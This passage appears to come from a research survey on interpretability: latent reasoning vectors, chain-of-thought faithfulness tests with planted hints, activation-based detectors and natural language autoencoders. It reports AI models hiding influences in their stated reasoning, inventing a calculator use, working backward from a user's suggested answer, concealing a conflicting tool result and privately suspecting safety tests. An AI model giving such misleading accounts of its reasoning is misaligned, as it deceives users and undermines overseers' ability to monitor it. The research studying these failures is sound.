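Better training can restore some of the model's lost response to edits. One version also trained each latent vector to predict the first token of the category reached in the written step it replaced. The final model followed 30 per cent of the edits and was more accurate than a model trained on the same shortened schedule without this added training target, which followed 10 per cent.

### Patterns that also appear without the mechanism

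In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) used a control to test the claim of parallel search. They trained a GPT-2 model in the same stages as Coconut but gave it fixed "pause" tokens in place of the vectors it would have fed back. The same search-like pattern appeared, so the pattern can't be evidence that the model carries a search from one vector to the next. A Coconut model trained with its stages partly shuffled showed the opposite pattern, even though it still fed its vectors back.

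They also removed the latent steps altogether:

| GPT-2 model | ProsQA | ProsQA, steps removed | Arithmetic | Arithmetic, steps removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Coconut, shuffled stages | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| Pause tokens | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Coconut depends heavily on its vectors for arithmetic but barely needs them for ProsQA. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, explain why it can still beat other models on ProsQA. They trained each model to answer directly, through written steps and through latent steps. Coconut models trained this way did as well on ProsQA without any steps as with latent steps. The advantage therefore seems to come from training on written solutions. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) makes a similar argument about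 a chess model, attributing its performance to its weights rather than to the vectors it produces while playing.

Vectors that the model doesn't need may still be able to affect its answer. When Aswal and colleagues greatly amplified selected directions in the ProsQA vectors, some answers changed. They conclude that a model's use of its latent steps is a matter of degree. That is reasonable, but an effect that appears only under strong amplification is weak evidence of how the model makes an ordinary decision.

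A large drop in accuracy when a model's vectors are removed doesn't prove that the model uses what they contain. *CALR* (2026) found that a visual latent reasoner needed its vectors to answer, even though vectors from different problems were interchangeable. Coconut's vectors don't seem interchangeable in arithmetic, since Jin and colleagues found that substituting vectors from another question often changed its answers.

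### Reading the vectors and editing them

For the problem about Carmen's puzzles, Dilgren and Wiegreffe read the most probable token at each position of a GPT-2 Coconut model. They found 30, then 40, then 70, with formatting symbols and an end-of-text mark in between. They found a complete correct solution in the readouts for 93 per cent of the arithmetic problems this model solved, if the solution could also take numbers from the question. For the other models they tested, the figure was 65 to 71 per cent. They found solutions taken from unrelated problems only 2 to 8 per cent of the time.

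They then changed numbers in the question to check what the readouts meant. If Carmen solved 6 crosswords, for instance, the 30 should become 60. They tested 460 selected problems. When the GPT-2 Coconut model answered correctly, every step of the decoded solution passed at least one of three such checks 93 per cent of the time, and all three 67 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that the readout tracks the intermediate result, but as Dilgren and Wiegreffe say, it doesn't show that the model uses that result to reach its answer. Aswal and colleagues give a reason for caution, because their pause-token model showed correct intermediate numbers more often than CODI did but solved fewer problems.

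Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, make the stronger claim that latent vectors are faithful, compressed versions of written steps. They averaged blocks of vectors, matched each block to a written step, and trained a linear map that could predict the model's activations for the written step from the block. Without the map, the block's most probable token matched the written step 38 per cent of the time. Because they chose which vectors belonged to which step, the match shows that the vectors contain related information, but not that the model divides its work in the same way.

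Their interventions give a mixed picture:

| Intervention | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all latent vectors | 10.7% |
| Keep only the first | 8.7% |
| Turn an early vector toward the answer | 21.5% |
| Nudge an early vector to make the right answer more likely | 24.1% |
| Transplant the vectors from another problem | 2.5% |
| Transplant written reasoning from another problem | 95.0% |

Chang and colleagues conclude that early vectors are critical and that a model's plan can be transferred to another problem. Their edits show that early vectors can steer the answer. But they calculated those edits from the desired answer, and such an edit can change the output even if the vector normally has little influence. Consistent with this, adjusting one vector changed more answers than removing them all. Keeping the first vector prevented only a small share of the changes, and the transplants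 hardly ever changed the answer. Chang and colleagues note that 48.3 per cent of the latent transplants shifted the model toward the other problem's answer, but we would expect about half to do so if the shifts were equally likely to go either way.

### Silent failures and depth

"Latent reasoning" is also used more loosely for anything an ordinary model works out in its layers without writing it down. *When Shallow Wins* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) studied this on 500 GSM8K problems in Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model that does not feed its hidden vectors back in as input. On 44 of the problems (8.8 per cent), the model had a "silent failure", meaning that its answer was wrong but its activations were similar across two runs, so similar activations do not guarantee a right answer.

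Their findings about depth are much weaker. They counted a "reasoning hop" wherever the change in activity from one layer to the next was in the largest quarter of such changes. By that definition, a 28-layer model has about seven hops on every problem, so it's no surprise that they found seven both with and without written reasoning. Their overall depth score had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.03), but that score could hardly vary.

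The study also classes only 18.4 per cent of the right answers as the product of stable, faithful reasoning. This figure rests on a hand-built score. The study reports that the score is higher on average for right answers than for wrong ones (0.79 against 0.56), but also that it correlates negatively with being right (−0.21). Both can't be true of the same score when each answer is either right or wrong.

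In an experiment on 50 problems, activity grew most in the late layers, but accuracy fell most when the researchers added noise to the middle layers. A display that highlighted the most active layers would have missed the layers that most affected accuracy.

### Task, size or training method

The studies agree that a model can produce latent steps that its answers don't depend on, and that answers to open arithmetic problems depend on these steps more than answers to ProsQA do. In the most useful comparison of tasks, Jin and colleagues trained GPT-2 Coconut models on the same GSM8K problems in two formats, one asking for a number and the other offering two choices. Early in training, replacing all the vectors with noise changed 64 per cent of the open answers and 32 per cent of the choices. By the end, the figures were 87 and 10 per cent. The answer format can therefore affect how much a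 model depends on its vectors even when the maths is the same, perhaps because choosing between two options allows more shortcuts. These were single training runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

The training method matters too. When training removed the written steps later, the loss of response on ProsQA also came later, and shuffling Coconut's training stages produced a model that did better at arithmetic without its latent steps. The role of size is less clear. Li and colleagues found that stronger models were less sensitive to losing a step, but the loss of response on ProsQA appeared both in GPT-2 and in a Llama model about ten times as large. The share of solutions that Dilgren and Wiegreffe could verify was up to 49 percentage points lower in the Llama version of Coconut than in the GPT-2 version. All these models are far smaller than current chatbots.

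Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of intervention. In Jin and colleagues' Llama version of CODI, setting all the vectors to zero changed 37 per cent of the ProsQA answers, while replacing each with the average vector for its position changed only 0.4 per cent. The model may be unable to handle zeros as input. Li and colleagues' figures, which come from zeroing, may therefore overstate how much the answers depend on what the vectors contain.

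### Steps of the network and steps of the reasoning

A latent step is one more pass through the network and does not necessarily correspond to one step of the reasoning. In the smallest modular problems, the six passes held copies of a single intermediate value. In problems with 31 updates, the six passes showed only the last one or two values. On ProsQA, the model made all six passes but needed them for almost none of its answers.

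Suppose a program displays "30, 40, 70" as the explanation of Carmen's total. These numbers probably mean what they appear to mean, because in most solved problems the readouts change correctly when someone changes the numbers in the question.

The evidence about cause is less direct. Removing the vectors makes Coconut much worse at arithmetic in general, but that doesn't show that the 30 contributed to the 70 in this problem. To find out, an experimenter could replace the vector that holds 30 with one from a problem where the crosswords take 60 minutes, and check whether the total becomes 100. Liang and Pan made similar swaps, but only in a three-layer model with a simpler task.

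It is harder to show that the vectors are a complete explanation, because the model still has access to the question when it answers. It might work out the crosswords in its latent steps and take the sudokus directly from the text, as Liang and Pan's model did with its last input. A test for this would block the model's access to parts of the question when it answers, while leaving the vectors unchanged.

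The program can save the vectors exactly for the report, and it doesn't draw them at random as a projective simulation agent draws its clips. But "30, 40, 70" is only a selection from them, which leaves out the positions where the lens showed only symbols. It also suggests that 40 followed from 30, although the two products are independent and the model could have computed them in either order or together.

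## Accounts in words, compared with the layers behind them

People can also ask a language model how it reached an answer, and they need no lens or probe to read the reply. But the model produces the reply as it does any other text, and nothing in that process ensures that the reply describes what the layers did to work out the answer. For a few simple questions, researchers have traced those layers closely enough to compare them with the reply.

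### Carrying the one

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered "95". When they asked how it got that answer, it wrote that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens to make 9. Schools teach this method, and it gives the right answer.

Inside the model, two calculations had run side by side:

- One estimated the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activated a feature for "the sum is near 92".
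- The other found the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to a number that ends in 9 activated a feature for "the sum ends in 5".

Together, the estimate of 92 and the final digit 5 give 95, which is 3 away from the estimate. The next closest number ending in 5 is 85, which is 7 away. The model doesn't have to carry a 1 because the estimate already puts the sum in the nineties.

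The model did combine the 6 and the 9, as its written account says, but it never carried the 1. This might not be apparent from the model's mistakes, because a person who forgets to carry gets 85, and so would a model that estimated the sum at 88 instead of 92.

Lindsey and colleagues found these steps with a replacement model, a second network that imitates the first using 30 million features that are easier to interpret. The imitation is imperfect, and they got satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. But they also intervened on the original model. The same last-digit feature is active when the model predicts the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, which it can get by adding 36 to 1959. Replacing that feature with the one for 9 + 9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. Kantamneni and Tegmark studied three other models in *Language Models Use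 Trigonometry to Do Addition* and found that they represent numbers along a helix and add by manipulating it, which doesn't look like carrying either.

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to two separate kinds of learning, since training never required the model's explanations of sums to match how it adds. The model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learned to add by whatever internal method made its predictions accurate.

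### Working forward, guessing and working backward

The model wrote its account of the sum after answering, so the account couldn't have affected the answer. A chain of thought is written before the answer and can affect it. Lindsey and colleagues traced three such chains in the same model, with quite different results.

In one example, the model had to find the square root of 0.64. Its layers actually computed the square root of 64, and it still got 8 when the user suggested a different final answer. In another, it needed the cosine of 23,423, which it can't work out directly. It wrote that it had used a calculator, but it didn't have one, and the trace showed no sign of a calculation, so it was probably guessing.

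In the third case, the model had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, and the user said they had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The model's layers divided 4 by 5, and the model then presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine. Its written chain went from the cosine to the answer, and 0.8 × 5 is 4, but the layers had worked backward from the user's answer. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the chain ended at the new one.

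A reader can't catch this by checking that each line follows from the one before. Showing that the answer depends on the chain wouldn't help either, since the model did multiply the 0.8 it had written.

### Planted hints

Tracing a model's layers is slow, so most tests of written reasoning use only the model's text. The experimenter asks a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint toward a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint evidently mattered, so the experimenter checks whether the written reasoning mentions it. If the model switches 200 answers and mentions the hint in 50 of those cases, the acknowledgement rate is 25 per cent.

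*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) credits Miles Turpin and colleagues with introducing this kind of test in 2023. They found that suggested answers and other biases in the prompt swayed models, but the models' explanations never mentioned them. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two models trained to reason at length. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The chains of thought that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so brevity doesn't explain the omissions.

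Young extended the test to 12 models with publicly available weights, using 498 questions and the same six kinds of hint. Across 41,832 runs, the hints changed the answer 10,276 times. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. Low rates are therefore not inevitable in written reasoning. However, all these models are older than today's leading ones, and one model's rate is weak evidence about another's.

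How often models acknowledged a hint also depended on the kind of hint. They acknowledged 35.5 per cent of hints that appealed to consistency and 53.9 per cent of hints that invited them to agree with the user. In another experiment that Young describes, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. Chains may thus be most likely to omit influences that led to right answers, which people are unlikely to look for.

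Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the models' private reasoning but only 28.6 per cent of the answers shown to users. Young takes this as a sign that models recognise the hint's influence and then suppress it. Some of the gap may exist because the answers are shorter. In either case, a user who sees only the answer is less likely to learn of the hint.

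These percentages depend on how the cases are classified. Young reports that three methods gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases, and that some methods hardly agreed with each other on hints to agree with the user. It isn't always clear whether a chain containing "the user suggests B, but let me check" counts as an admission of being influenced.

Planted hints are artificial, but the problem also appears without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models given ordinary questions sometimes justify answers that come from an unstated bias, or take illogical shortcuts. Models trained to reason at length still did this, but less often.

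### Must a faithful chain mention the hint?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that these tests mistake incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. A network spreads its computation over many elements at once, so any explanation in sentences has to leave most of it out. Omitting a hint therefore doesn't prove that the rest of the explanation is false.

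Researchers tested three small models with three hints: a Stanford professor's opinion, a label in the prompt's metadata, and black squares marking an option. In every setting, at least 80 per cent of the chains of thought were unfaithful by the usual standard. The researchers then tested the same chains in other ways. When they replaced the whole chain with three dots and asked for the answer again, it changed in over 20 per cent of cases in many settings, and in 60 per cent for one model with the black squares. They also trained a model to unlearn single steps of its reasoning. For the same model, this changed the answer in at least half of the cases they could test.

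So these chains often did affect the answer. Whether a chain affects the answer is a separate question from whether it leaves something out, as with the missing hint, so a chain can pass one test and fail the other. The chain with the invented cosine would probably pass the three-dots test.

A further experiment asked whether the models would mention the hint if they had more chances. Zaman and Srivastava drew 128 chains per question and calculated

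faithful@k = average of [ 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k) ]

Here n is the number of chains that switched to the hinted answer, c is how many of those mentioned the hint, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k chains out of n. The result is the chance that at least one of k chains mentions the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, this chance reached nearly 0.9 at k = 16 for one model but stayed below 0.5 for the others. With the metadata and the squares as hints, it barely rose as k increased.

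They read the rise as a sign of incompleteness, because a model that never mentions the hint would not improve with more attempts. That inference is fair, but the number can make a single chain seem more complete than it is. If each chain had a 13 per cent chance of mentioning the professor, the chance that at least one of 16 would mention him or her would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or 89 per cent. A user normally reads only one chain, which in this example would omit the professor 87 per cent of the time.

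For their last argument, they used causal mediation analysis and found that part of a hint's effect passes through the chain even when the chain doesn't mention the hint. The hint changes which facts the model writes down, and those facts then lead it to the hinted answer. The chain correctly describes how the facts led to the answer but leaves out why the model wrote down those facts.

How far this excuses the omission depends on what the reader wants to know. Someone can check the argument without hearing about the professor, but someone asking why the model chose B needs to know about the hint, because in these tests the model would have chosen something else without it. That makes leaving it out hard to defend as compression. Zaman and Srivastava are right that such a chain needn't be false, but it is still incomplete, and an honest account of the choice would mention the professor.

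According to Young, Bowen Baker and colleagues hold that a chain may be useful for catching bad behaviour even if it doesn't mirror the model's computation, as long as it tends to contain signs of that behaviour. This is a reason to keep reading chains, but not to accept any one of them as the explanation of a decision.

### Can the layers expose an unfaithful chain?

If text alone is unreliable, a program might compare it with the layers. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection*, built a detector called VERITAS that uses the Jacobian lens, the tool that turns middle-layer activations into words. It works as follows:

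1. The researchers collect pairs of chains for the same question, one labelled faithful and one unfaithful.
2. They feed each chain to a language model, split it into five equal stretches, and average the activations at the ends of sentences and clauses.
3. For every layer ℓ and stretch p, they compute the average difference between the pairs, Δ(ℓ, p) = average of [h_faithful(ℓ, p) − h_unfaithful(ℓ, p)].
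4. They use the lens to find the words that best match each difference. These "anchors" include "text", "provided" and "assess".
5. For a new chain, a simple classifier looks at how strongly the activations match the anchors, which anchors they match, and how the matches change through the layers and the text.

The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on faithful and unfaithful chains, over five sets of questions. Guessing scores 0.5.

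| Method | Layers of Qwen3-4B | Layers of Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| VERITAS | 0.749 | 0.737 |
| Probe on the chain's last word | 0.637 | 0.644 |
| Language model judging the text | 0.575 | 0.502 |

VERITAS clearly beats the alternatives in this comparison, but the judges were small models with seven or eight billion parameters, and the VERITAS figures are for the best-scoring combination of features.

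The labels are a bigger problem. In one of the five sets, a chain counts as faithful if it acknowledges a misleading hint, a standard that Zaman and Srivastava dispute. A careful reader can also see this acknowledgment in the text, so the judges' poor scores on that set mostly show that the judges were weak. In the other four sets, expert annotators decided which chains were faithful. VERITAS has learned to predict these labels, so it can't be more accurate than they are.

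The activations VERITAS uses also don't usually come from the model that wrote the chain. Ten models wrote the chains in the first set and four wrote the rest, but the researchers read the layers of Qwen or Llama, which they call "replay models", as these processed the finished text. VERITAS may therefore detect how another model represents an unfaithful chain. This fits the finding that a classifier trained on Llama's layers kept 81 to 89 per cent of its accuracy when applied to Qwen's. VERITAS may be useful for flagging unfaithful chains, but it doesn't show what the original model was doing when it gave its reasons.

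### Concepts shared with the direct answer

Another 2026 study does use the layers of the model that wrote the chain. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, had five models answer each question twice, once directly and once after writing a chain, and kept the cases where the answers agreed. With a sparse autoencoder, they listed the features active at the moment of answering in each run. They then removed the shared features from the direct run and measured

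Δp = P(answer) − P(answer with the shared features removed)

Suppose features A, B, C and D are active in the direct run, and B, C and E are active after the chain. Two of the five features are active in both cases. If removing B and C lowers the probability of the answer from 90 to 30 per cent, Δp is 0.6.

The overlap between the runs was generally high, but it predicted Δp only weakly, so here too a correlation is poor evidence of cause. Cases with above-median overlap were only 8 per cent more likely than others to have an above-average causal effect.

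Removing the shared features usually lowered the probability, while removing the same number of other active features had almost no effect. Wang and colleagues treat a large Δp as a sign of a faithful chain. That seems too generous, because both runs include the same question, so many of the shared features may come from the question rather than the chain. Removing the strongest features in the direct run had only a slightly larger effect than removing the shared ones, which suggests that the two sets largely overlap. The test also doesn't compare the chain's sentences with the features. When the researchers did so in a case study, some of the shared concepts that mattered to the answer were missing from the text.

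### Deciding first and explaining afterwards

An agent that drives a car or moves a robot arm can write its reasoning before it acts or after. With v for what it sees and is told, r for the written reasoning and d for the decision, the two orders are

reasoning first: p(r | v) × p(d | r, v)

decision first: p(d | v) × p(r | d, v)

*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared accounts in words with the layers behind them on navigation decisions from the carmaker Li Auto. The scores are F1, out of 100.

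| Order | Score |
|---|---|
| No written reasoning | 73.49 |
| Reasoning first | 72.14 |
| Decision first | 74.50 |
| Reasoning first, replaced with mismatched reasoning | 11.84 |
| Reasoning first, with its directions randomly reversed | 16.80 |

When the reasoning came before the decision, it strongly influenced what the agent did. If the text said left, the agent generally went left, whatever the camera showed. This is about as strong as causal evidence gets for written reasoning, but it holds for one kind of decision. When the same agent had to plan an exact path, mismatched reasoning raised its average error only from 1.83 to 2.00 metres.

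That power was also a weakness, because mistakes in the text led to driving mistakes. Agents that decided first did slightly better than those that reasoned first. The same was true of robot arms, which succeeded 69.2 per cent of the time when deciding first and 67.1 per cent when reasoning first. Written reasoning raised the score of a weaker version of the driving agent from 63.73 to 68.89, and a more concise, better organised style of reasoning raised the stronger agent's score to 73.85.

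Lin and colleagues report that the contribution of reasoning falls to zero when the decision comes first, as expected, since the text doesn't exist yet. They didn't test whether the later explanations were true. An agent built this way is like Claude explaining its sum. It may give the real reason or the kind of reason people usually give, and the order of events shows only that the explanation didn't cause the decision. Designers may have to choose between an agent whose stated reasons control its actions and one that acts a little better.

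The position paper *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (Wang, 2026) argues that researchers should expect the real reasoning to be in the hidden activations and treat the text as a partial view of it. Wang weighs this against two other views, that the written steps are themselves the reasoning and that they help mainly by giving the model more time to compute. Results on some tasks support the second of these views, since meaningless filler words can bring much of the same benefit.

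The addition case and the invented cosine fit Wang's view, but the driving agent is a clear exception. Wang allows for exceptions where a task forces the model to work through explicit steps, and names results that would count against the view in general. For example, a series of experiments with equal amounts of computation might show that changing the text affects answers more than changing the activations does. Some of the evidence is weaker than Wang suggests, including Coconut's results on logic puzzles, which barely depended on its latent vectors. The view is a sensible default, but testing whether it holds for a particular agent still requires changing the text and observing the effect.

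### Describing an activation in prose

Where the Jacobian lens gives single words, a natural language autoencoder, which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed at Anthropic, gives whole sentences. It consists of two copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer, V, receives one activation and writes a description of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor, R, receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces

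L = average of ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where h is the original activation. The researchers report the result as the share of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is a perfect copy. Both networks first practise on summaries of text that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote, which gets them to between 0.3 and 0.4. Further training brings them to between 0.6 and 0.8.

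Several findings suggest that the descriptions carry real information. Before Claude Opus 4.6 had begun the second line of a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", the verbalizer described a plan to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and changed related words to match. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activation. "Rabbit" disappeared from the rhymes, and "mouse" or "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense.

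In a harder case, a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Claude usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers much more likely. The edited words didn't name an odd or even number, so the edit seems to have changed the model's reason and not just its answer. However, the behaviour didn't reappear when the researchers used the public version of the model.

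Descriptions have also led researchers to facts they could check. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions kept mentioning a Russian-speaking user, even before anything in the question plausibly suggested one. The researchers suspected faulty training examples and found some in which the questions had been translated into English but the answers were left in the original language.

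Another case resembles the sum of 36 and 59. A user asked Claude to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which the experimenters had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, so a user would have assumed that the answer came from the tool. According to the descriptions, Claude had worked out 491 before using the tool and went back to that number. A separate trace of the model's features supported this.

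Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account of the work, reports results from safety testing. The descriptions suggested that Claude suspected a test in 16 per cent of trials of destructive coding, although it never wrote this, and on 26 per cent of problems in a standard programming benchmark, compared with less than 1 per cent of real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against treating these percentages as the model's actual degree of suspicion, because they flagged a whole transcript if any of 50 sampled descriptions mentioned a test. However, the measure changed in the expected direction when they made tests more realistic or pushed the model's activations toward suspicion.

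In another experiment, an AI auditor had to discover the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. Without access to the training data, it succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the descriptions, compared with less than 3 per cent with other tools.

### False statements in a good reconstruction

The descriptions also contain many mistakes. For the rabbit couplet, one quoted the line "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. For a text about Korean history, the verbalizer named a source that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about a text's general theme were right more often than specific details, and that statements repeated across several neighbouring words were more reliable. The rate of false statements stayed about the same throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

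One reason is that the reconstructor can learn to ignore some of what it reads. If mentions of a white jacket never help it rebuild an activation, a description can get the same score with or without the jacket. Deleting true statements hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to identify individual errors.

A deeper reason is that the score never refers to what words mean. Let σ exchange "rabbit" and "mouse" wherever they occur in a description. Build a new verbalizer V′(h) = σ(V(h)) and a new reconstructor R′(z) = R(σ(z)). Exchanging the words twice restores the original text, so

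R′(V′(h)) = R(σ(σ(V(h)))) = R(V(h))

The new pair rebuilds every activation exactly as well as the old one, but it describes every rabbit as a mouse. The repair agent's labels could be swapped in the same way if only its final remedy were rewarded. Here, training on summaries ties the words to their usual meanings, and a penalty helps by keeping the verbalizer's writing from drifting too far. In early runs without that training, some descriptions became garbled even as the reconstruction score rose.

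Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a private code in the descriptions by rewording them, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so the information isn't hidden in odd phrasing or word order. But a pair of networks that consistently swapped the words for two concepts could still reconstruct well after all of these changes. The edit from rabbit to mouse is a better check, because networks that swapped those two words would have described the plan as "mouse" from the start.

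Even an accurate description, with a score of 0.7, misses 30 per cent of the variance. The missing part could matter a great deal, as a small share of the variance did in the Jacobian lens experiments.

The verbalizer may also add its own conclusions, since it is a full language model. Given an activation that contains "spider" and "legs", it could write that the model is about to answer 8, even if no layer has computed 8 yet. Readers can check an invented quotation against the prompt, but they have no text to check a claim about the model's thinking against. The researchers based their rule of trusting recurring themes on errors that can be checked against the prompt, and they can only assume that it also holds for errors that can't.

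## Cases where no single sequence of steps can be read off

In the mistakes described so far, the agent went through a definite sequence of states and the account misreported it. In a quantum version of projective simulation, there may be no such sequence, because the agent need not be on any particular clip between percept and action. Ordinary small networks pose a different problem, because many incompatible accounts of what their internal numbers compute pass the same tests, even though anyone can record every one of those numbers.

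### Two steps that don't add up

A classical PS agent's policy adds up the probabilities of its separate paths. It can do so because its walk obeys the Chapman–Kolmogorov condition. For an agent that starts on clip c₁ and reaches clip c₃ two steps later, the condition is

P(c₃|c₁) = Σ over c₂ of [ P(c₃|c₂) × P(c₂|c₁) ]

The chance of an outcome is the sum of the chances of reaching it through each possible intermediate clip.

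Fankhauser and colleagues show how this fails for the smallest quantum memory, a qubit with two configurations, 0 and 1. If it starts at 0, the chance of finding it at 1 after n steps is

P(1|0) = sin²(nωΔt/2)

where ω is the speed of the qubit's oscillation and Δt is the length of a step. Suppose we choose the step so that ωΔt = π/2. One step then moves the qubit with probability 1/2, whichever configuration it starts from. Two classical steps of this kind would take it from 0 to 1 with probability 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/2. The quantum evolution gives sin²(π/2) = 1.

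The difference arises because quantum mechanics assigns each route an amplitude, which can be negative or contain i, the square root of −1. To find the probability of an outcome, we add the amplitudes of all the routes that lead to it and square the size of the sum.

| Route from 0 | Amplitude | Probability if someone checks halfway |
|---|---|---|
| Stay, then move to 1 | −i/2 | 1/4 |
| Move to 1, then stay | −i/2 | 1/4 |
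| Stay, then stay | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Move to 1, then back to 0 | −1/2 | 1/4 |

The amplitudes of the two routes to 1 add up to −i, whose squared size is 1, and the amplitudes of the two routes back to 0 cancel. Physicists call both effects interference.

Suppose configuration 1 is a clip that triggers the antivirus. The agent runs the antivirus every time, and a customer asks whether it was already on that clip after the first step. The agent has no record that could answer this. Someone who checked halfway would find the agent on each clip equally often, but the check would destroy the interference, and the agent would then run the antivirus only half the time. The check would therefore give a correct answer about a different process from the one the customer asked about.

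### Definite clips or memoryless steps

A classical walk is at a definite clip at each step, and its next step depends only on the current clip. Fankhauser and colleagues show that a description of quantum evolution generally has to give up one of these properties.

| Description | Definite clips | Next step depends only on the present | All step probabilities positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical PS | Yes | Yes | Yes |
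| Quantum, with history | Yes | No | Yes |
| Quantum, memoryless | No | Yes | No |

If we keep definite clips, each step has to depend on earlier history. For the qubit, the agent must end the second step on the clip where it did not start, so it moves if it stayed in the first step and stays if it moved. A program could generate and display such a path. But in Fankhauser and colleagues' general construction, the chance of the next clip depends only on the starting clip and the number of steps, not on the clips in between. The definite middle clip in the path would have no influence on the action, so it would fail the question of cause.

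In a restricted family of quantum systems called stabilizer systems, the last two positions of a single system can determine the next one. With five positions, numbered 0 to 4, one possible rule is to multiply the current position by 3, subtract the previous one and keep the remainder after division by 5. Under this rule, an agent that reached position 2 from position 1 goes to 0, while an agent that reached 2 from 4 stays at 2. An explanation of a single step therefore has to show both the current and previous positions.

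We can keep the steps memoryless by describing the qubit with the probabilities that a reference measurement would give for its four outcomes if someone carried it out. These four probabilities fully specify the qubit's state and determine the next four, but some of the weights connecting them are negative. For the step used above and a standard choice of outcomes, the weights leaving each outcome are 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and −1/2. They add up to 1, as probabilities should, but no agent can make a jump with probability −1/2. No outcome ever has a probability above 1/2 either, so the qubit is never definitely in any of them. Fankhauser and colleagues therefore treat these labels as coordinates rather than as clips that an excitation can occupy. A display could show how the four probabilities change from step to step, but it would not show a walk from thought to thought.

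A single sequence of steps can be read off again when the probabilities at each step depend only on the clip probabilities at the step before. This happens if the evolution never creates a superposition, a combined state in which routes can interfere, or if contact with the surroundings destroys the interference at every step (decoherence). With decoherence, a saved path is as good a record as in classical PS, but the qubit reaches 1 after two steps with probability 1/2. The agent therefore no longer always ends on 1, which was the behaviour that needed explaining.

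Jacob Barandes has proposed that quantum systems do occupy definite configurations and follow history-dependent laws. Fankhauser and colleagues show that this picture is a special case of their description with definite clips, but don't claim that it describes what physically happens. Even the number of steps is partly a choice, because quantum evolution is continuous and whoever describes it decides where to divide it.

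### Forty-five thousand readings of one network

An ordinary neural network has no such gap in its history. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual tests single out one explanation of what such a network does. They trained very small networks to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One of these networks had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough to search thoroughly.

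They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that lead from input to output, and kept the 85 that always gave the right answer when run alone. For each neuron in these circuits, they then listed every logic gate, such as "and" or "or", consistent with its activations. This gave an average of about 536 readings per circuit and 45,543 in total. They did not count readings that merely exchanged 0 and 1, so the extra readings don't come from the kind of relabelling possible in the repair agent's middle layer.

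They also searched in the other direction, starting with two algorithms for XOR and looking for groups of neurons that responded to interchange interventions exactly as an algorithm's intermediate values would. They found matches for both algorithms, with a total of 159 different placements in the network.

Their list of readings for another XOR network helps show where the extra readings come from. One neuron's activation is highest when both inputs are 0, lower when exactly one is 1, and lowest when both are 1. If we draw the line between the upper two levels, the neuron means "neither input is 1". If we draw it between the lower two, it means "the inputs are not both 1". These meanings differ, but each can be part of a reading that passes. With three values instead of two, the neuron could be read as tracking how many inputs are 1, so some of the ambiguity comes from allowing only yes-or-no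 gates.

Other readings in the list hardly disagree. Two of them differ only in whether a later neuron computes "not both, or neither" or simply "not both". These gates give the same result for every input, because if neither input is 1, they are not both 1. The figure of 45,543 therefore overstates the number of real disagreements. The tests also ruled out all but four of 56 formulas for XOR in this second network.

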